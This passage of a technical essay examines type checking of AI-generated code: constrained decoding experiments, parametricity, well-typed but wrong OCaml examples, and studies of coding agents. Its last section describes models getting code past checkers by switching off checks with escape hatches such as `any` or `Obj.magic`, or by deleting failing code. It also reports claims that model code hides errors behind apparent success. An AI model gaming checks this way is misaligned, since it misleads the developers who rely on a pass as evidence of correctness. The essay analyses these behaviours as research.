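The constrainer makes these decisions by searching a graph. Each point is a type, and each arrow is an operation that reads a member, calls a function or applies an operator. Reading the member `toString` of a `number` leads to `() => string`, the type of functions that take no arguments and return a string. Calling such a function leads to `string`, so the search succeeds and the constrainer allows `.toString`.

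Some members return functions, whose members return further functions, so the search could run forever. The constrainer therefore skips types that are more complex than both the starting type and the goal type, unless they contain a basic type the search has not yet encountered. As a result, the search can miss a valid route, but every route it finds is valid. The constrainer is sound, meaning that every program it allows to finish is well-typed, but it is not complete, because it also blocks some valid TypeScript.

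The prototype has about 11,000 lines of Python, compared with more than 427,000 lines in the TypeScript compiler, and it blocks much more than exotic types. It does not support classes or types defined in the program, most imports, or calls to a function before its definition. It also doesn't infer return types, and it requires the model to annotate every function's parameters and result.

### Opposite results on the same tasks

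Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Nearly all the compilation errors were type errors, so a perfect grammar check would have removed only 9% of the failures to compile on HumanEval and 5% on MBPP. The type constrainer removed 75% and 56%. Functional correctness, the share of programs that pass the tests, rose by a relative 3.5% to 5.5%. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. When the task was to repair a program that did not compile, correctness rose by a relative 37%. With the constrainer, the median program took 39% longer to generate on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

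A year later, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same constrainer with the same models on the same two collections. They generated about 100,000 programs at three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). Functional correctness was lower with the constrainer in all 24 combinations of model, collection and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At the lowest temperature, for example, Qwen2.5 32B solved 72.3% of HumanEval with the constrainer and 82.3% without it.

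The next table sets the two experiments side by side, on HumanEval at temperature 1, which both used.

| Correct programs | No constraints (2025) | With constrainer (2025) | No constraints (2026) | With constrainer (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 28.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 74.7% |
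| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 40.8% | 39.4% |

The unconstrained figures agree to within three percentage points, so the disagreement comes from the constrained figures. Mündler and colleagues first generated each program without constraints. They kept it if it compiled and otherwise generated a new one with the constrainer switched on. They did this to imitate a constrainer that supports all of TypeScript, but a program that doesn't compile is always wrong, so replacing it could raise the score but not lower it. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constrainer to every program from the first token, including programs the model would have got right by itself.

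In the 2025 design, the constrained side also got a second attempt that the unconstrained side did not. A fairer comparison would have given the unconstrained side a plain retry, and the repair experiment suggests how well that would work. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B was given programs that had failed to compile, along with the error messages, and corrected 65% of them without constraints and 71% with constraints. Gemma 2 2B corrected 12% without constraints and 21% with constraints. A strong model can apparently get most of the benefit from an ordinary compiler and another try.

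The two results are compatible. Mündler and colleagues show that the constrainer is useful as a fallback after a failed compilation, at least for weak models. Biagiola and colleagues show that this particular constrainer does harm when it is always on.

### What happens after a blocked token

One HumanEval task is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote a loop that calls `isPalindrome` and defined that function further down, which TypeScript allows. The constrainer accepts only names that already exist, so it stops this program after the letters `is`. Those letters also begin the name of an existing function, `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is "not a number". With the constrainer on, the model completed the name as `isNaN` and later put the palindrome test into a helper called `isN` that nothing calls, so the program is well-typed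 but incorrect. In other runs, the model repeated the same tokens until it reached the time or length limit.

Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. The constrainer rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

When a filter wrongly refuses a finished program, the model can start again. When it does so during generation, the model has to continue from the part already written, using tokens it gave a low probability. The resulting program passes the check but may well be wrong. Runs that hit a limit account for at most 3.5 of the 10 points that Qwen2.5 32B lost at the lowest temperature. The prototype also crashed on some programs, and the rest of the loss came from programs that finished but failed their tests.

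Blocking tokens distorts the distribution of programs even if the constrainer makes no mistakes. Suppose a model continues with A in 90% of cases and with B in 10%. Only one in a hundred of its programs is well-typed after A, while all of them are after B. If we generate whole programs and discard the ill-typed ones, well-typed programs with A make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all attempts and those with B make up 0.1, so about 8% of the remaining programs contain A. Constrained decoding allows A because a valid continuation exists, and then blocks all the invalid ones. As a result, 90% of the programs contain A, each with an ending to which the model gave a low probability.

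A small OCaml function shows how this can go wrong. The task is to test whether a text has more than 80 characters, and the model has written

```ocaml
let is_long (s : string) : bool = s >
```

The model has written `s >` where it needed `String.length s >`, and constrained decoding cannot go back to fix it. If the model's next token is `80`, the constrainer blocks it, since only a string can follow. The obvious string is `"80"`, and `s > "80"` compiles, but it compares the two strings alphabetically. An ordinary compiler would have rejected `s > 80`, and the model could then have corrected the left side.

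Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to its finished programs. At the lowest temperature, constrained programs were significantly less probable than unconstrained ones on 22% of the tasks, and most of the other tasks showed no clear difference. For Gemma 2 2B, the difference disappeared on tasks it solved both with and without constraints. Fine-tuning the models to suit the constrainer narrowed the gap in correctness but did not always close it.

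### A complete constrainer and some damaged ones

Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple language for configuration files, to separate the effect of gaps in the constrainer from the effect of constraining itself. A TOML file consists mostly of lines such as `port = 8080`. TOML's grammar is small enough for a complete constrainer, one that allows every valid file. They removed one feature at a time from the constrainer and gave three models 100 tasks, each with a known correct file.

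| Files identical to the correct one | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete constrainer | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Comments forbidden | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Dotted keys forbidden | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| All optional spaces forbidden | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| Only the space before `=` forbidden | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

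The complete constrainer helped the weakest model a great deal but did not help the strongest, Qwen3-Coder-Next. Excluding runs that timed out, that model made syntax errors in only 0.2% of its files, so the constrainer had almost none to prevent.

Forbidding a single space, which has no effect on a file's meaning, reduced that model's score by 97%, mostly because its runs timed out. Forbidding comments or dotted keys (a short way to write nested entries, as in `a.b = 1`) made no difference. The damage depends less on how much of the language a constrainer excludes than on what the models habitually write. Forbidding all optional spaces excludes more files than forbidding just one, yet it did less harm to two of the three models. An OCaml constrainer without support for polymorphic record fields might never cause trouble, whereas one without pattern matching would ruin most programs.

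This experiment concerns grammar, and this report has no comparable experiment for types. Still, the result suggests that the loss in TypeScript came more from gaps in the prototype than from constraining the model's output.

### Open types in an unfinished program

The TypeScript constrainer nearly always has a definite type to search for, because it makes the model annotate functions before writing their bodies. Hindley–Milner languages don't require these annotations, so after `let f x y =`, the types of `x` and `y` are unresolved type variables that depend on code the model hasn't written yet.

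Unification handles part of this problem rather well. Each finished piece of code adds equations between types, and later code can't remove them. If the current equations have no solution, no continuation will give them one, so the constrainer can block the token at once. If they do have a solution, unification finds the most general one, which excludes no valid continuation. The general version of Damas and Milner's theorem covers this case, but language extensions that lose principal types also lose this guarantee. The equations must also come from finished pieces, because `f x` may be a complete application or the beginning of `f x y`.

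Open types make the constrainer less helpful because they cause it to detect errors later. Without annotations, `let is_long s = s > 80` is well-typed, with type `int -> bool`. The first conflict arises at a later call such as `is_long name`, where `name` is a string. Blocking `name` might lead the model to write `is_long (String.length name)`, which is right, but nothing guarantees that it will.

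A search for routes between types would also be less informative in OCaml. Inside an open bracket, `|>` can pass the current value to any function, so nearly every half-written expression has some valid ending. An exact constrainer would therefore seldom block anything before the closing bracket.

The `isPalindrome` problem depends on the language. OCaml requires a helper function to be defined before the code that uses it, so rejecting an undefined name is usually correct. The exception is mutual recursion, where `let rec f … and g …` lets `f` call `g` before `g` is defined. Haskell and Elm allow top-level definitions in any order, so a constrainer for them would have to accept unknown names, give each one a fresh type variable, and compare it with the definition once the model writes it. The constrainer could then no longer block an invented function name immediately, unless the code referred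 to it as part of a library module.

None of the constrainers described so far covers a whole Hindley–Milner language. *Play by the Type Rules* (2025) uses type inference to derive constraints, but only for the values that a model supplies inside a database query, which is a much smaller problem than constraining a whole program.

The most promising approach for inferred types comes from work on Rust. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues complete an unfinished program with placeholders and run the ordinary compiler on the result. A missing expression becomes a call to a generic function that can return any type, and the compiler infers which type the context needs. Some error messages, such as "type annotations needed", mean only that the rest of the program is missing. The system ignores that message inside an unfinished function until generation ends. If the compiler finds a real error, the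 model receives its partial program with the error message and starts again.

Starting again lets the model change code it has already written, which removes the trap in the `is_long` example. It also makes missed dead ends tolerable, because a later check will catch them, whereas in constrained decoding the model could never leave them. A false alarm would make the model revise good code, so Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues designed the system never to reject a beginning that can still be completed. For a small formal model of Rust, they proved in the proof assistant Lean that the check has this property and that it also catches every dead end by the end of a statement. For the full language they give only informal arguments.

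The method was tested with seven models on translating C code to Rust and on using recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, fewer programs failed to compile and more were correct than when the model got compiler feedback after the program was finished. The method needs only the text that a model produces, while constrained decoding needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Companies generally do not give users of their strongest models access to these probabilities, so only the companies themselves can use constrained decoding with those models.

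OCaml looks well suited to the same treatment because `assert false` is a ready-made placeholder. If a model has written the first two lines below, software can add the third.

```ocaml
let receipt prices =
  let line = "Total: " ^ total prices in
  assert false
```

The program is now complete, and the compiler reports the type error on the second line before the model has written anything that depends on it. OCaml also reports some errors prematurely, and the software would need to ignore them. For example, a file that so far contains only `let cache = ref []` does not compile, because the value restriction leaves the type of the list's elements undetermined, though the next function in the file usually determines it.

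### Choosing typing rules instead of tokens

All these methods correct a model that writes text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis*, had the model build programs out of typing rules instead. Their system, TyFlow, starts with the goal "an expression p of type t", where both p and t are unknown. The model picks a rule, unification fits the rule to the goal, and the rule's conditions become new goals. The program `(fun x → x) true` takes four steps:

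1. The model picks the application rule. Now p is `p1 p2`, and the new goals are p1 : t1 → t and p2 : t1.
2. For p1 it picks the function rule. Now p1 is `fun x → p3`, where x has type t1, and the new goal is p3 : t.
3. For p3 it picks the variable rule and supplies the variable `x` and the type `bool`. Unification sets both t1 and t to `bool`.
4. The remaining goal is p2 : bool, and the model picks `true`.

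These are essentially the rules that Algorithm W applies, used in the opposite direction. If a rule does not fit the goal, unification fails and the software discards that choice, so every finished program is well-typed. The model also receives the current goal at each step, so it doesn't have to work out the required type from a long text. The model has to choose any types that the rules leave open.

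Huang and colleagues trained CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters, to generate programs in this form. They used SuFu, a specialised functional language with only 290 available programs, and a subset of Java. On the SuFu test tasks, the share solved by the first candidate rose from 24.1% to 37.9%, and compilation errors fell from 83.1% to zero. In Java, compilation errors fell from 38.5% to 3.5%, and the remaining errors came from checks outside the type system, such as the check for unreachable code. The share of Java tasks solved rose only from 10.45% to 11.94%, a difference of one task in a small test set.

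They argue that a model gains more from learning the type system than from an external check that throws away its mistakes. The evidence is mixed. On SuFu, the ordinary model solved 24.1% of tasks, or 31.0% once a filter discarded the programs that did not compile. The new representation also solved 24.1% without any checks. Checking the grammar raised this to 27.6%, and checking the types raised it to 37.9%, twice the gain from the filter. Giving the model the current goal did not help the first candidate, but it raised the share of tasks solved by at least one of ten candidates from 44.8% to 53.45%.

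TyFlow's checks may have worked so well because it develops several candidate programs at once. When one reaches a dead end, TyFlow drops it and continues with the others, so it doesn't force the model to finish a program that has already gone wrong. Using TyFlow requires retraining the model on programs in the new form. CodeT5 is also very small by current standards, and in the TOML experiment the benefit of constraints disappeared in a model that rarely made the errors they prevent.

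## Mistakes that well-typed programs still contain

Code that passes the type check without using escape hatches or trying to game the checker can still get the task wrong. About four in ten of GPT-5's OCaml programs that compiled were wrong. A type leaves more room for error when more functions have that type.

### How many functions share a type

We count only functions that are total (they always return a result) and pure (they do nothing besides return it). Two functions count as one if they return the same result for every input. The lecture slides *Algebraic data (types and semirings)* (2018) show that if type a has |a| values and type b has |b|, there are |b|^|a| functions of type a → b, because each of the |a| inputs can lead to any of the |b| results.

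| Type | Pure, total functions | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| `'a -> 'b` | 0 | nothing in the input can supply a `'b` |
| `'a -> 'a` | 1 | return the argument |
| `'a -> 'a -> 'a` | 2 | return the first argument, or return the second |
| `bool -> bool` | 2^2 = 4 | return the argument, its opposite, always `true`, or always `false` |
| `int64 -> int64` | (2^64)^(2^64) | anything at all with 64-bit integers |

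The number of possible functions from 64-bit integers to 64-bit integers has about 355 quintillion digits. If a task calls for one of these functions, the type check excludes none of the others. But if the task's type is `'a -> 'a`, only the right answer passes the check, provided that the function is pure and total.

The formula doesn't cover the first three rows, because a type variable has no fixed number of values. Their counts depend on the rule that a polymorphic function must work the same way for every type. A function of type `'a -> 'a` can only return its argument. It cannot add 1 to the argument or reverse it, because the argument might be neither a number nor a list.

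### Parametricity

John Reynolds turned this observation into a theorem in 1983. According to *The Essence of Reynolds*, by Brookes, O'Hearn and Reddy, the prevailing view at the time was that types only classify values and rule out errors, and Reynolds argued that they also enforce abstraction. Wadler then showed in *Theorems for free!* (1989) how to derive facts about a function from its type alone. The underlying property is called parametricity.

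The theorem treats each type as a relation between values:

- Two values of a basic type such as `int` are related if they are equal.
- Two lists are related if they have the same length and each element of one is related to the element at the same position in the other.
- Two functions are related if they turn related arguments into related results.
- For a type variable, we may choose any relation R between the values of any two types.

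Parametricity means that every polymorphic function is related to itself, whichever relations we choose between the types substituted for its type variables. Wadler proves this for System F, which includes every Hindley–Milner program without recursion or side effects.

Suppose we apply a function r of type `'a list -> 'a list` to a list xs with elements x0, x1, ..., x(n−1).

1. Let R relate the number 0 to x0, 1 to x1, and so on up to n−1, and relate nothing else.
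2. The lists [0; 1; …; n−1] and xs are then related, since they have the same length and their elements match up under R.
3. By the theorem, r [0; 1; …; n−1] and r xs are related too.
4. These two results therefore have the same length. Wherever the first contains a number j, the second contains xj. The first can contain only numbers from 0 to n−1, because R relates no others.

The function r can drop, repeat or rearrange elements, but it cannot change them or make new ones. Which elements it returns, and in what order, depends only on the length of the list. If r [0; 1; 2] is [2; 0; 0], then r ["x"; "y"; "z"] must be ["z"; "x"; "x"].

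A pure, total function of type `'a -> 'a` must be the identity function, but OCaml functions need not be pure or total. The university course chapter *Parametricity* gives three functions of this type that are not the plain identity function: one prints a message before returning its argument, one raises an exception and one runs forever. If a function of this type returns anything, it still returns its argument.

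OCaml's built-in comparison weakens parametricity more, because it accepts values of every type and yet inspects them. The function `let sort xs = List.sort compare xs` has type `'a list -> 'a list`, but the order of its result depends on the elements, not only on the list's length. Haskell avoids this by recording the comparison in the type, as `Ord a => [a] -> [a]`. Wadler shows that parametricity still holds for such types if the relation R must respect the operations that the type mentions.

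### A type that exposed an infinite loop

The inferred type of the faulty list reversal `rev` showed that it could only return an empty list. Koenig, in *An anecdote about ML type inference*, describes a similar case from learning ML at Bell Laboratories. The exercise was a merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results. In OCaml, the main function would read

```ocaml
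let rec sort xs =
  match xs with
  | [] -> []
  | _ ->
    let (p, q) = split xs in
    merge (sort p) (sort q)
```

Here `merge` compared integers, so Koenig expected the type `int list -> int list`. The compiler accepted the program but reported `'a list -> int list`, the type of a function that takes a list of any element type and returns a list of integers. A sorting function can't have that type, because its output consists of the elements of its input. Koenig first thought the compiler had a bug.

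Because of a bug, `sort` never finishes on a non-empty list. It eventually reaches a one-element list, and splitting that gives the same list and an empty one, so `sort [5]` calls `sort [5]` again. Type inference doesn't detect endless recursion, but no branch of the function puts an element of the input into the result, so no equation connects the input's element type to the result's. The missing line, `| [x] -> [x]`, stops the recursion and supplies that equation, and the type becomes `int list -> int list`.

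Koenig then made the comparison function a parameter. With the line still missing, this general version has the type `('a * 'a -> bool) -> 'b list -> 'a list`. It has no values of type `'a` to put in its result, so it can only return an empty list, raise an exception or run forever. The same is true of any function of type `'a list -> 'b list`.

Both versions pass the type check, but the OCaml compiler's `-i` option prints the types it infers. A script could use these to flag every function whose result type contains a type variable that no argument can supply values for. It would flag the general version, because the comparison function takes values of type `'a` but never returns one. It would not flag the integer version, because its result type contains no type variable. It would also wrongly flag functions that create empty containers, such as `Hashtbl.create`, and functions that always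 raise an exception, such as `failwith`.

### Well-typed and wrong

Most mistakes leave no trace in the type. OCaml accepts all of the programs below, and the first is simply wrong about the calendar.

```ocaml
let is_leap year = year mod 4 = 0
```

A leap-year function with the correct type, `int -> bool`, can still return `true` for 1900, which was not a leap year. The code is internally consistent but conflicts with a fact that the program doesn't contain.

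The next function should search the sorted array `a`, between positions `lo` and `hi`, for the first element greater than `x`.

```ocaml
let rec find a x lo hi =
  if lo >= hi then lo
  else
    let mid = (lo + hi) / 2 in
    if a.(mid) <= x then find a x mid hi
    else find a x lo mid
```

The first recursive call should start at `mid + 1`. As written, once `hi` is `lo + 1`, `mid` equals `lo` and the function can call itself forever with the same arguments. When the search starts at position 0, it finishes only if `x` is smaller than every element. Koenig's loop was visible in the inferred type because the function never returned an element of its input. Here the returning branch fixes the result type, so the inferred type is the same as for the correct function.

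An incomplete pattern match fails on some inputs instead of looping.

```ocaml
let rec last = function
  | [x] -> x
  | _ :: rest -> last rest
```

`last` raises an exception on an empty list. Adding `| [] -> failwith "empty"` completes the match, but the function still raises an exception in that case. No total function has the type `'a list -> 'a`, because an empty list contains no element to return. ML types don't record which exceptions a function can raise, so callers get no warning from the type.

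Index and arithmetic errors also appear only when the program runs.

```ocaml
let newest prices = prices.(Array.length prices)
let mean xs = List.fold_left (+) 0 xs / List.length xs
```

`newest` fails on every array because positions start at 0 and the last one is the length minus 1. `mean` works except on an empty list, where it divides by zero. Both errors raise an exception at run time. The OCaml manual describes an option, `-unsafe`, that removes these run-time checks for speed, after which an access outside an array can do anything. A filter should therefore compile with its own options instead of those in a build file that the model wrote.

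The checker cannot tell apart two arguments of the same type.

```ocaml
let discount price percent = price - price * percent / 100
let sale = discount 20 150
```

The caller wanted 20 percent off a price of 150, which is 120. The program computes 150 percent off a price of 20 and gets −10.

Confusing two kinds of text can be a security flaw. This function builds a query for a database:

```ocaml
let find_user name =
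  "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" ^ name ^ "'"
```

A well-typed program can still allow SQL injection. If it inserts a website visitor's name directly into the text of a query, a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` makes the query's condition true for every row, so the query returns all users. A safe program sends the name to the database separately from the query, but the type checker doesn't enforce this when the name and the query both have type `string`.

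Finally, ML types do not show what a function does to the outside world.

```ocaml
let square n =
  let log = open_out "log.txt" in
  output_string log (string_of_int n);
  close_out log;
  n * n
```

An OCaml function that multiplies an integer and also writes to a file can have the type `int -> int`, the same as a function that only multiplies. If it opens the file with `open_out`, which empties an existing file, each call erases the previous entry. The type would also be the same if the function sent the number over a network.

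### What warnings and Elm would catch

OCaml's compiler warns about some code it accepts. Elm, whose type system is also close to plain Hindley–Milner, is stricter, mainly because its designers left out exceptions and unrestricted side effects. The table shows how each compiler would handle the programs above, rewritten in Elm where necessary.

| Fault | OCaml's warnings | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule in `is_leap` | none | accepts it |
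| Endless search in `find` | none | accepts it |
| Missing case in `last` | warning 8, with `[]` as the example | rejects it |
| Deliberate exception in `last` | none | has no exceptions |
| Bad index in `newest` | none | lookup returns an optional value |
| Division by zero in `mean` | none | returns 0 |
| Swapped arguments in `discount` | warning 6, if the parameters have labels | accepts it |
| Injection in `find_user` | none | accepts the text |
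| Hidden file access in `square` | none | rules it out, since outside effects appear in types |

Elm replaces some crashes with wrong values. An Elm version of `mean` returns 0 for an empty list. A program that displays an average rating of 0 may be harder to debug than one that crashes.

Labels let an OCaml programmer name a function's parameters, as in `let discount ~price ~percent = …`. Callers can then write `discount ~price:150 ~percent:20`, with the arguments in either order. OCaml still accepts a call without labels, but warning 6, on by default since OCaml 4.13, flags it.

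By default, no OCaml warning stops compilation. A filter that checks only whether a program compiles will accept `last`, so it should treat warning 8 as an error. This raises s, the share of correct programs the filter rejects, because the exhaustiveness check also warns about some matches that never fail at run time.

```ocaml
let sign n =
  match n with
  | n when n > 0 -> 1
  | n when n < 0 -> -1
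  | n when n = 0 -> 0
```

These cases cover every integer, but OCaml warns anyway because it doesn't determine when the conditions after `when` are true. Replacing the last pattern with `_` removes the warning. *Warnings for pattern matching*, which explains the method behind OCaml's check, describes a rarer false alarm in which the missing case would require a value of a type that has no values.

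Rejecting every program that style and warning tools flag would be a mistake. Lang and colleagues ran these tools on the programs that had passed all their tests. Only 44% of GPT-5's correct OCaml programs had no issues flagged, so a filter that required a clean report would have discarded more than half of them. Most of the issues concerned readability, such as redundant parentheses and semicolons.

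GHC also warned about missing cases in some of the Haskell programs. Exercises often specify that an input will not be empty, so a missing case can be harmless there. A larger program may not enforce that condition.

### Where models' mistakes fall

Type checking would be a more effective filter if models mostly made mistakes that a type checker can detect. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, using a search they later extended to June 2026. The studies most often reported functional bugs, where code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. This partly reflects what researchers chose to look for, and many of the studies used models that are now several generations old.

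Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 people who work with model-written code. The respondents found syntax errors and low-level bugs the easiest to fix. They found misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases hard to diagnose, and misunderstandings the hardest to repair. The most troublesome mistakes are therefore mostly like those in `is_leap` and `mean`, which a type checker accepts.

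*Unreliable in Practice?* counts errors that a machine can recognise. Seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and the larger GPT-oss 120B, solved contest problems in four languages, none of which has a Hindley–Milner type system.

| Programs | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to compile | 12,304 | 9,953 | 6,996 | 23,416 |
| Compiled but had a run-time error in a test | 9,135 | 5,605 | 8,279 | 11,038 |
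| Share of these errors found at compile time | 57% | 64% | 46% | 68% |

The compiler found 61% of these errors overall, but the study left out programs that ran normally and printed a wrong answer, so the compiler's share of all faults must be lower. One category of run-time error was an out-of-bounds index, the mistake in `newest`. OCaml's type checker would accept most such programs too. The generated code, including code from GPT-4.1-mini, also often lacked basic input checks.

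Rust has the strictest compiler of the four languages, but it still had the most run-time errors. This doesn't mean that strict checking causes crashes, because the number of run-time errors depends partly on how readily faults are detected while the program runs. A Rust program stops when it uses an out-of-bounds index, whereas a C program may carry on with whatever lies next in memory, and a test then records a wrong answer or no fault.

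Security flaws are also common in generated code, though the best-known figure is old. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of the code from an early version of GitHub Copilot contained vulnerabilities, and later work in which newer versions still often produced insecure code. Those tasks were mostly in C and Python. A well-typed OCaml program that uses no unsafe features cannot overrun a buffer or use memory after freeing it, which rules out a large class of C vulnerabilities. This protection comes partly from garbage collection and run-time bounds checks, which Python also has. Injection flaws and missing permission checks are as easy to write in OCaml as in other languages.

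Models may also be prone to one fault that is especially hard to notice. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, argues that model-written code tends to fail quietly, by catching an error and returning something that looks like success. An OCaml example would be

```ocaml
let load path =
  try In_channel.with_open_text path In_channel.input_all
  with _ -> ""
```

A function that reads a file might return an empty string if the file is missing or unreadable. Its type is `string -> string` whether or not the read succeeds, so the type checker accepts it. Parris suggests that training causes models to write such code, because people who rate a model's code mark down a crash more than a wrong or degraded result.

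To test the idea, Parris wrote a scanner with fixed rules for such patterns and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group. The AI group had the higher rate in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript alike, so TypeScript's type checker had not removed the difference, though none of the three is a Hindley–Milner language.

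This evidence is only suggestive. Parris alone proposed the hypothesis, wrote the rules and counted the results, and acknowledges that some of the flagged code may be intentional. The data also cannot show that training is the cause. The scanner reported 44 times as many problems as a language model did when it reviewed the same kind of code. Parris takes this as a sign that models also miss silent failures in review, but a scanner that flags too much would produce the same ratio.

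### Cheaper tests and reviews

One can accept that well-typed programs can contain all these mistakes and still defend type checking. It can be combined with other checks, and removing one class of faults makes the others easier to find.

For some types, parametricity lets us work out exactly how much testing the type saves. Suppose a model has written a function to reverse a list. If its type is `int list -> int list`, a test on [0; 1; 2; 3] establishes its behaviour only on that list. If its type is `'a list -> 'a list` and it is pure and total, the same test establishes its behaviour on every list of four elements, of any type. A test on [7; 7; 7; 7] would be nearly useless, because it couldn't show which element went where. Other lengths need their own tests, since the function could treat them differently. For a pure, total function of type `'a -> 'a -> 'a`, a single test with two different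 values is enough.

Types also help people who reason about programs by hand. An earlier paper had derived an algorithm for compiling pattern matches, using nine general theorems about functions such as `map` and `sort`. Wadler found that five of the nine followed immediately from the functions' types.

Type checking can find errors in code that tests seldom run, such as code for handling a full disk or a malformed file. One of the patterns that Parris's scanner looks for is a test suite that covers failures less thoroughly than normal use. The type checker won't detect that `load` hides an error, but it will detect an error-handling branch that calls a function that doesn't exist or returns a number where the caller needs text. It adds less in code that tests do run, because any test that runs a line with a type error will normally expose it, and the 34 practitioners found low-level bugs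 easy to fix.

How much type checking helps depends on how the model writes its code. A sort that takes its comparison function as a parameter would have exposed Koenig's bug more clearly than one written for integers, and a general `reverse` needs fewer tests than one restricted to `int list`. Asking a model for the polymorphic version is therefore worthwhile even when the task involves only integers.

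## What models do when passing the check is the goal

So far the checker has acted as a filter, removing some of the programs a model writes. In practice, its verdict often influences what the model writes. Developers train models on the verdict, prompt models to satisfy the checker, or send back error messages until the program compiles. Each of these methods raises the share of programs that pass but makes a pass weaker evidence that the program is correct.

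In the invented example from the filter calculation, the checker rejected 200 wrong programs and 50 correct ones out of 1,000, which raised the share of correct programs from 50% to 60%. Suppose a script sends the 250 rejected programs back to the model until they all compile. If the 50 correct ones stay correct and the model makes none of the other 200 correct, 500 of the 1,000 accepted programs are correct, which is the same 50% as without the check. To keep the share at 60%, at least 150 of the 250 repaired programs would have to be correct.

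Drawing a completely new program after each rejection does not have this effect. For any one task, the mixture of accepted programs stays the same, and the script only uses more tokens. Edits or training do harm when they turn a wrong program that fails the check into a wrong program that passes it. This lowers r in the filter formula and leaves p unchanged.

Retrying can greatly increase the pass rate. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), models could use compiler errors to repair their programs in up to five attempts, and the pass rate of one model, Qwen 3, rose from 18.0% to 97.4%. The researchers compared the programs with reference solutions but did not test whether they worked, so the increase is little indication of how many were correct.

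A model can get a faulty program past the type checker without fixing it. It can turn off part of the check, write code that has the right type but does the wrong thing, or delete the code that fails.

### Switching off part of the check

Most typed languages have documented ways to bypass the type checker. Programmers need them to call C libraries, for example, or to add types to an old program one file at a time.

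| Language | Escape hatch | What it does | What the guarantee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | `any` | turns off most checks on a value | errors in whatever the program does with that value |
| TypeScript | type assertions and non-null assertions | put the author's statement in place of the inferred type | the link between the type and the actual value |
| TypeScript | suppression comments | hide the errors on a line or in a file | everything the checker found there |
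| OCaml | `Obj.magic` | gives a value any type | type safety |
| Haskell | `unsafeCoerce` | gives a value any type | type safety |
| Haskell | `unsafePerformIO` | runs side effects inside an expression whose type shows none | the rule that types reveal side effects, and sometimes type safety |
| Rust | `unsafe` | permits a few operations that the compiler cannot verify, such as following a raw pointer | memory safety, unless the author has got those operations right |

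TypeScript and Rust are not Hindley–Milner languages, and TypeScript is unsound even without `any`. In OCaml and Haskell, the escape hatches invalidate a soundness theorem, which assumes that every built-in operation behaves as its type states. OCaml's `Obj.magic` has type `'a -> 'b`, but no pure, total function can behave as that type states. It returns its argument unchanged, under a false type, so the theorem does not cover programs that use it. Compiled OCaml code does not check types as it runs, so treating a number as a string can crash the program or corrupt its memory.

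The failure can appear far from its cause. Even if a function contains no escape hatch, the theorem no longer protects it once another part of the program passes it a value with a false type.

`unsafePerformIO` makes Haskell's type system unsound in a way that the value restriction prevents in ML. Haskell doesn't need this restriction for ordinary mutable cells, because creating a cell is a side effect, and the rules for side effects keep the cell's type from becoming polymorphic. `unsafePerformIO` hides the side effect, so the checker can give the cell a polymorphic type.

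### How often models use escape hatches

Lee, Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, counted escape hatches in pull requests, which are changes that a developer or an agent proposes to a shared project. From about 38,700 requests to TypeScript projects, they selected those that concerned types, first with a keyword search and then with GPT-4o. This left 545 requests from five coding agents and 269 from people. The agents' requests added an average of 2.16 `any` types each, compared with 0.24 for the people's.

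Lee and colleagues describe the agents as nine times more likely to introduce `any`, but that figure is a ratio of averages, not of likelihoods. They also report a Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about six `any` types per request. Both averages are far below that, so a small number of requests must have added a great many while most added few or none.

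Requests from agents also contained more kinds of advanced type features, averaging between 5.5 and 6.7, compared with 2.7 for requests from people. This count includes type assertions and non-null assertions, but also harmless features. Agents may have made larger changes or worked on tasks that involved more types, and the study describes no adjustment for size. Among the agents, Cursor added 2.46 `any` types for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

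Project maintainers merged 45.8% of the agents' pull requests but only 25.3% of those from people, from which Lee and colleagues inferred that reviewers may let type problems through. But maintainers also rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of those from people. If the rest were still open, maintainers had accepted about 52% of the agents' pull requests they had decided on, and about 91% of those from people.

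The data are from October 2025, so the agents are at least a year old. GPT-4o's choices also influenced the sample. It is impossible to tell from the counts why an agent wrote `any`. The agent may have been silencing an error, may not have known the type, or may have been following surrounding code that already used `any`.

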